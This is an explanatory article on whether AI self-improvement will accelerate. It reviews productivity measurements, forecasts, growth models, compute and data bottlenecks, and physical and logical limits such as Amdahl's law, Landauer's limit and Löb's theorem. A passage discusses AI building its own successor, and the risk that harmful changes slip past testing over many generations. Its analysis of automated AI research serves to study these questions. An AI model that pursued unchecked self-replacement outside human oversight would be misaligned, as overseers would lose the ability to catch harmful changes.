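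Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figure that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the rise in productivity that the engineers reported. Line counts are an imperfect measure of productivity because AI makes long programs easy to write, and a short change that speeds up training can be worth more than thousands of lines that don't.

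Measuring effort is more informative than counting lines of code. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which a contributor added code representing a very high level of effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. This suggests that AI makes large contributions more common, but building a programming tool is a different job from finding a better way to train models.

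Evidence about research itself is more mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models tend to beat people on optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but they solve few of the hardest debugging problems. A model that makes better individual decisions may still not run a project well, since one bad choice early on can waste months of otherwise good work.

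METR studied whether AI agents keep making progress as they spend more on a task. The task was to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model called NanoGPT, which volunteers also compete to do. METR estimated from interviews that each 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements for much less, but it found hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars, while people could still make progress by spending more.

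*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can't reach the high branches. Giving it more time, or buying more robots of the same height, soon stops helping. The NanoGPT result comes from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on intensively, so an agent might find more on a new problem. The result also applies to only one generation of agents. If each new model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, the loop can continue, at a speed that depends on how many new improvements come within reach each time.

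Actual progress in AI is the final test of whether returns to self-improvement diminish, but measurements of it are so far too noisy to settle the question. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, and by about 15 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. But the second period lasted only seven months, and each model's score has a margin of error of about three points, so the true rate over those months could have been anywhere from about 8 to 23 points a year. Even a clear acceleration wouldn't prove that AI had caused it, because companies were also spending far more on chips and staff.

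### What forecasters expect

In a small METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

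These forecasts differ more in tone than in substance. Clark would be right if an AI built its successor without people, even if it took as long as they would have and growth didn't triple. Growth could also triple with people still in charge of the research. METR's forecasters made their predictions nine months before Clark made his, and Clark works for a company that sells AI to programmers. Neither forecast is a measurement of *r*, but both are compatible with progress that is faster than today's and far short of an explosion.

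### Experiments that would narrow the range

It would be most useful to know how much more research a laboratory does when it gets a better model. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure this. Comparing two models one point apart would be very hard, because the difference between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the ordinary differences between teams. If the output of similar teams varies by about half of the average, a trial would need some 175 teams in each group to detect even a 15 per cent effect. With models eight points apart, the better model would double a team's output at the 9 per cent rate and multiply it by about 3.4 at the threshold rate. A much smaller trial could distinguish these outcomes if it measured completed research instead of lines of code.

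A second trial would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would show how much an automated laboratory could achieve without new chips, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, though better informed than an outsider's.

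Researchers could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data by training models at several sizes with each combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. If the new algorithms helped only the largest models, or the new data accounted for most of the gain, estimates of *r* for a loop on fixed hardware would have to be lower. Epoch AI would like to see such tests at larger scales than Gundlach and colleagues used, though only a few companies could afford them at the size of the best current models.

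Those companies already have some of the missing information, including how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and roughly how many of their technical advances came from AI. If they published yearly totals, outsiders would have much better figures for the numerator and denominator of the fraction that defines *r*. Repeating the NanoGPT test with each new model would be fairly cheap and would show whether agents still run out of ideas after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

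## Bottlenecks and hard limits on self-improvement

Even if returns to research are high enough for acceleration, progress may fall short of expectations, because research needs not just ideas but also computers for experiments, time to train each new model and, for now, people. A bottleneck is an input or step that can't speed up with the rest. It slows the self-improvement loop and may stop it from accelerating, but progress continues, and people can often find a way round it. A hard limit is a maximum set by physics, mathematics or logic that no amount of effort can raise, so progress ends there.

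### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which explains why extra processors help less than extra speed, applies to any process in which only some steps get faster. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, that part takes *f*/*s* of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. So:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). If *f* is nine tenths, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten.

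| How much faster AI makes its part | Whole job, if AI does 90% | Whole job, if AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times as fast | 9.2 times as fast |
| 100 times | 9.2 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times as fast | 91 times as fast |
| Infinitely | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |

Once AI does its part of the work 100 times as fast, speeding up that part further saves little time, while extending AI to most of the remaining work saves far more. The law therefore sets a fixed limit on the overall speedup only if the share of work that AI can't do stays the same.

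*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a growth model around this point. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation lets quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

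AI efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an intelligence explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this percentage is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

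The capability figure also depends on Tadepalli's bold assumption that research tasks vary in length in the same way as the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. But even a short task can be hard for AI if nobody can check the answer. The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments and training, which many sceptics consider the main bottleneck.

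### Labour and computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If an automated laboratory had a million times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). σ is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. If σ is zero, firms need the two inputs in fixed proportions. For example, a car factory needs four wheels for each car, and extra wheels are useless. If σ is very high, either input can easily replace the other.

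If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, unlimited labour can speed up research only up to a limit while computing power stays fixed. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calculates that limit for several values of the elasticity, giving labour and computing power equal weight.

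| σ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Estimates for other parts of the economy mostly imply a maximum between 2 and 100 times. For American manufacturing, σ is about 0.7, which implies a maximum of roughly six times. Progress would continue once the maximum was reached, but it would gradually slow if ideas kept getting harder to find while the laboratory's research effort could no longer grow.

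In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper over the period compared with researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as firms do when one input is a good substitute for another. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that a fixed stock of chips needn't prevent an explosion.

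They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. If the price of computing power halves but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Under this assumption, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, as firms do when they can't replace something. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

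The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption gives every company the same number of full-sized experiments every year, even though the calculation is supposed to show how companies changed that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how companies divide their computing power.

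The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold. They still describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Davidson argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself, and that better software lets each experiment use less computing power. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The self-improvement loop then increases both research labor and the number of experiments.

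A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the best current model are informative, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of possible full-sized experiments has fallen, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require such experiments. It could still depend on them to some extent, since the number of researchers rose rapidly over the same period and may have made up for the shortage.

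Smaller test runs could let laboratories do more experiments on the same chips. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict the full-sized result, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized experiment. But small tests can mislead. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network roughly quadrupled when the training budget rose 30-fold, so testing both designs only at the smaller size would have understated that advantage. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing at several sizes and extrapolating the trend, which works as long as the trend continues.

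Developers can improve an AI system without retraining the model by writing a better harness, giving the model better tools or making it run more efficiently on the same chips. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. But these improvements may run out quickly. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help much more with some parts of model-building than with others, so progress may come in "growth spurts". Each spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the parts that AI can't improve slow progress.

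Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI. Those estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

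He concludes that σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, so computing power would matter little at first and a great deal later. Even at first, a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, compared with 32 times if it is 1. His range depends partly on his judgement that a maximum pace below 30 times today's is implausible, which is much of what sceptics dispute. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

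### Retraining, chips and data

Forethought names two major obstacles to a software explosion: fixed computing power and the time it takes to train each new model. Training can take months, and thinking faster doesn't shorten it. But a laboratory can use part of each software gain to shorten training. If training takes 90 days and software becomes ten times as efficient, the laboratory can train a much better model in 90 days or an equally good one in nine. The more of the gain it uses to save time, the less is left for improving the model. If training time has a minimum, then what Ord calls the generation time has one too.

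More chips would ease both problems, but they take longer to produce than software. Making an advanced chip takes months, and building a new factory takes years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. A software loop that finished within a year would have to rely almost entirely on chips that already existed or were on order. AI could design better chips in the meantime, but factories would still need time to make them.

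Data is a bottleneck mainly where it comes from slow events. If it takes a month to find out whether an answer was right, 1,000 copies of a model can attempt the task at once, but none can learn from the result any sooner. Mathematics and programming don't have this problem, because a computer can check an answer in seconds. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a finding that most past improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data. If that continued, a shortage of data would become less serious as software improved.

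### Lossy self-improvement

Even with enough chips and data, an automated laboratory might use them badly. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He identifies three sources of friction that he thinks will waste more and more of the effort as companies add computing power and agents.

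1. AI is good at improving a single measurement, such as a model's error rate on a test. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others, and a lower error rate doesn't always make a model more useful.
2. Extra agents bring smaller and smaller gains. A researcher who directs three or four of them gets a lot more done, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
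3. Laboratories have limited money and chips, and people compete over who gets them. Lambert considers this a smaller problem, but one that better models won't remove.

He saw a similar promise fail during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022. Many people expected "AutoML", software that automatically searches for better model designs, to transform AI research, but it never changed his job.

The first point fits other evidence, including the NanoGPT test, in which an agent soon ran out of improvements. The second is partly about human managers, whom a fully automated laboratory wouldn't need. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, but he doesn't measure how quickly it would get worse. Sumner's Bun project supports both sides, since about 64 copies of Claude did useful work at once, but only after he had stopped them from disrupting one another.

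AutoML is a weak comparison, because it could only search among options that people had defined, whereas a language model can propose new ones. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Friction of this kind is a good reason to expect less acceleration than the simplest models predict, but it doesn't rule out acceleration.

### Physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, roughly 240 million times Landauer's minimum.

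The true gap is much smaller, because one operation erases many bits. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third takes thousands of switching steps, most of which discard information. If an operation erases 10,000 bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 24,000. Wires and leaking current also waste energy. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips made with the present kind of transistor could become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as those then in use. That is fewer than eight doublings, which would take 15 to 23 years at one every two or three years. A different technology could go further. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that never discarded any could in theory use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

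The ultimate physical limit is much further away. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. An H100 would have to double in speed about 119 times to match that, which would take nearly 240 years at one doubling every two years. Lloyd counted simpler operations than the chip's, but adjusting for this removes only about a dozen doublings. A computer at Lloyd's limit would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing, at a temperature of around a billion degrees.

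Energy supply would stop exponential growth much sooner. If data centres drew one gigawatt and their consumption doubled every year, after about 27 years they would need as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. These figures leave room for AI far beyond today's, but they concern hardware and don't show how much software could improve on existing chips.

### Search and forecasting

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a much faster computer can solve only slightly larger ones. For example, suppose a lock has a row of switches, each up or down, and opens for only one combination. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations. A computer that tries 10^18 combinations a second can check all of them for 84 switches within a year. With twice the computing power, it could handle 85 switches in that time, and with a million times as much, 104. If Lloyd's one-kilogram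 computer had been running since the Big Bang, it would have reached about 227.

This limit already constrains blind search, and self-improvement can't move it far. But few useful problems are like the lock, where a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. SAT solvers, the logic-checking programs with the highest estimated *r* in Epoch AI's comparison, often handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of switches, because patterns in those problems let the program rule out most combinations at once.

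Nobody has proved that every problem of this kind needs exponentially growing time in its hardest cases either. The Exponential Time Hypothesis assumes this for a standard type of logic problem. If OpenAI's refutation of October 2026 is correct, there are methods for that type that can handle 10 or 100 more variables, instead of one, when computing power doubles. Those methods might still be too slow for problems of practical size.

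Chaos limits forecasting in a similar way. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends a forecast by 6.6 days, and a million times as precisely by 40 days. The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that detailed forecasts might be impossible beyond two or three weeks, however good the measurements. Today's forecasts are useful for about ten days, so if Lorenz's estimate is right, even a superintelligence could at most roughly double their range.

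Chaos would prevent even a superintelligence from foreseeing everything, but it has little effect on self-improvement. Finding a better training method doesn't require predicting chaotic systems such as the weather. Steering a chaotic system is also often easier than predicting it. For example, a pilot can't forecast each gust of wind but can correct for it when it comes.

### Limits of logic

*On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) discusses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in logic. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "error". Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts,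 so the checker would be wrong. For the same reason, no AI could have a perfect test of whether any proposed successor is better than itself.

By Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" can already prove the statement. A consistent system therefore can't show in advance that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI that replaces itself only when it can prove that the change is safe. To approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, it would have to show that whatever the successor proves is true, which the theorem rules out. The simplest way around this is to give the successor weaker rules, but the rules would then get weaker with each generation.

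Rice's theorem rules out a method that can verify the behaviour of every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. Engineers have proved that some programs do exactly what their specifications require, and an AI could restrict itself to designs it can check. Developers today instead train a model and test it. If the model makes no mistakes in 30,000 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 similar cases.

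The past decade of AI progress shows that testing is enough for self-improvement, so these theorems don't prevent it. They matter more for safety. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of a harmful change that the tests missed, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one would be only 37 per cent.

### Approximate answers and small advantages

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied to arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He notes that theorems about a problem's difficulty usually concern perfect answers to the hardest cases, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through 1,000 towns can be extremely hard, but ordinary programs quickly find routes only a few per cent longer, which are good enough for a delivery company. People face the same mathematical limits as machines, so these limits alone don't show that machines can't surpass people.

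Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. A competitor with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round wins a match of 101 rounds about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 1,001 rounds about 99.9 per cent of the time. Even if gains in intelligence brought steeply diminishing improvements in test scores, a slightly more intelligent system could therefore still win nearly every long contest in business or war.

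This is a convincing reply to the claim that mathematics makes superintelligence harmless or impossible, but it is less relevant to whether self-improvement accelerates. AI research mostly involves solving problems rather than beating rivals, and being slightly better than another laboratory doesn't make the next improvement any easier to find.

### How much room software has left

None of these limits shows how far software could improve on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate this for a simulation that Forethought published in August 2025. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast.

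Davidson and Houlden compare the computation used in AI training with that used in human learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years. They guess that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28 operations, so software could improve roughly 10,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the range at 100-fold to a million-fold.

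They then list ways in which a mind could learn more efficiently than people do:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a human lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
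| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better co-ordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between about 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought the top figure was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlapped, so they reduced it to 10^10. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 10^6 to 10^16. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year from hardware and software together, that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

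The simulation combines this range with three others. Automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8. The returns to research start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. The third range is for how strongly progress responds to extra researchers working in parallel.

In about 60 per cent of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years did. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so even three years of progress in one year would be dramatic.

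With the middle values, software progress stops accelerating long before it stops altogether. Returns fall from 1.2 to 1, the threshold for acceleration, after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If the limit is 10^11 times the starting level, software will have improved about 70-fold by then. It keeps improving after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

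Allowing for the time it takes to train new models hardly changed the results, because the laboratory could use some of its software gains to speed up training. A version in which automation arrived gradually had a larger effect. It raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about 18 per cent to 32 per cent, partly because it started further from the limit and with higher returns. The simulation sets σ at 1, so a shortage of computing power slows research but never caps its speed. If σ is 0.83 or less, the results are too high, especially for the fastest scenarios.

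Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that its inputs are very uncertain, above all the distance to the limit. Several entries in the table are little more than guesses. The largest assumes that the human brain follows a rule about how much data language models need, which it may not. The initial speed-up matters just as much, since halving it doubles the time every later stage takes. One of the main sources for it is a survey of five researchers.
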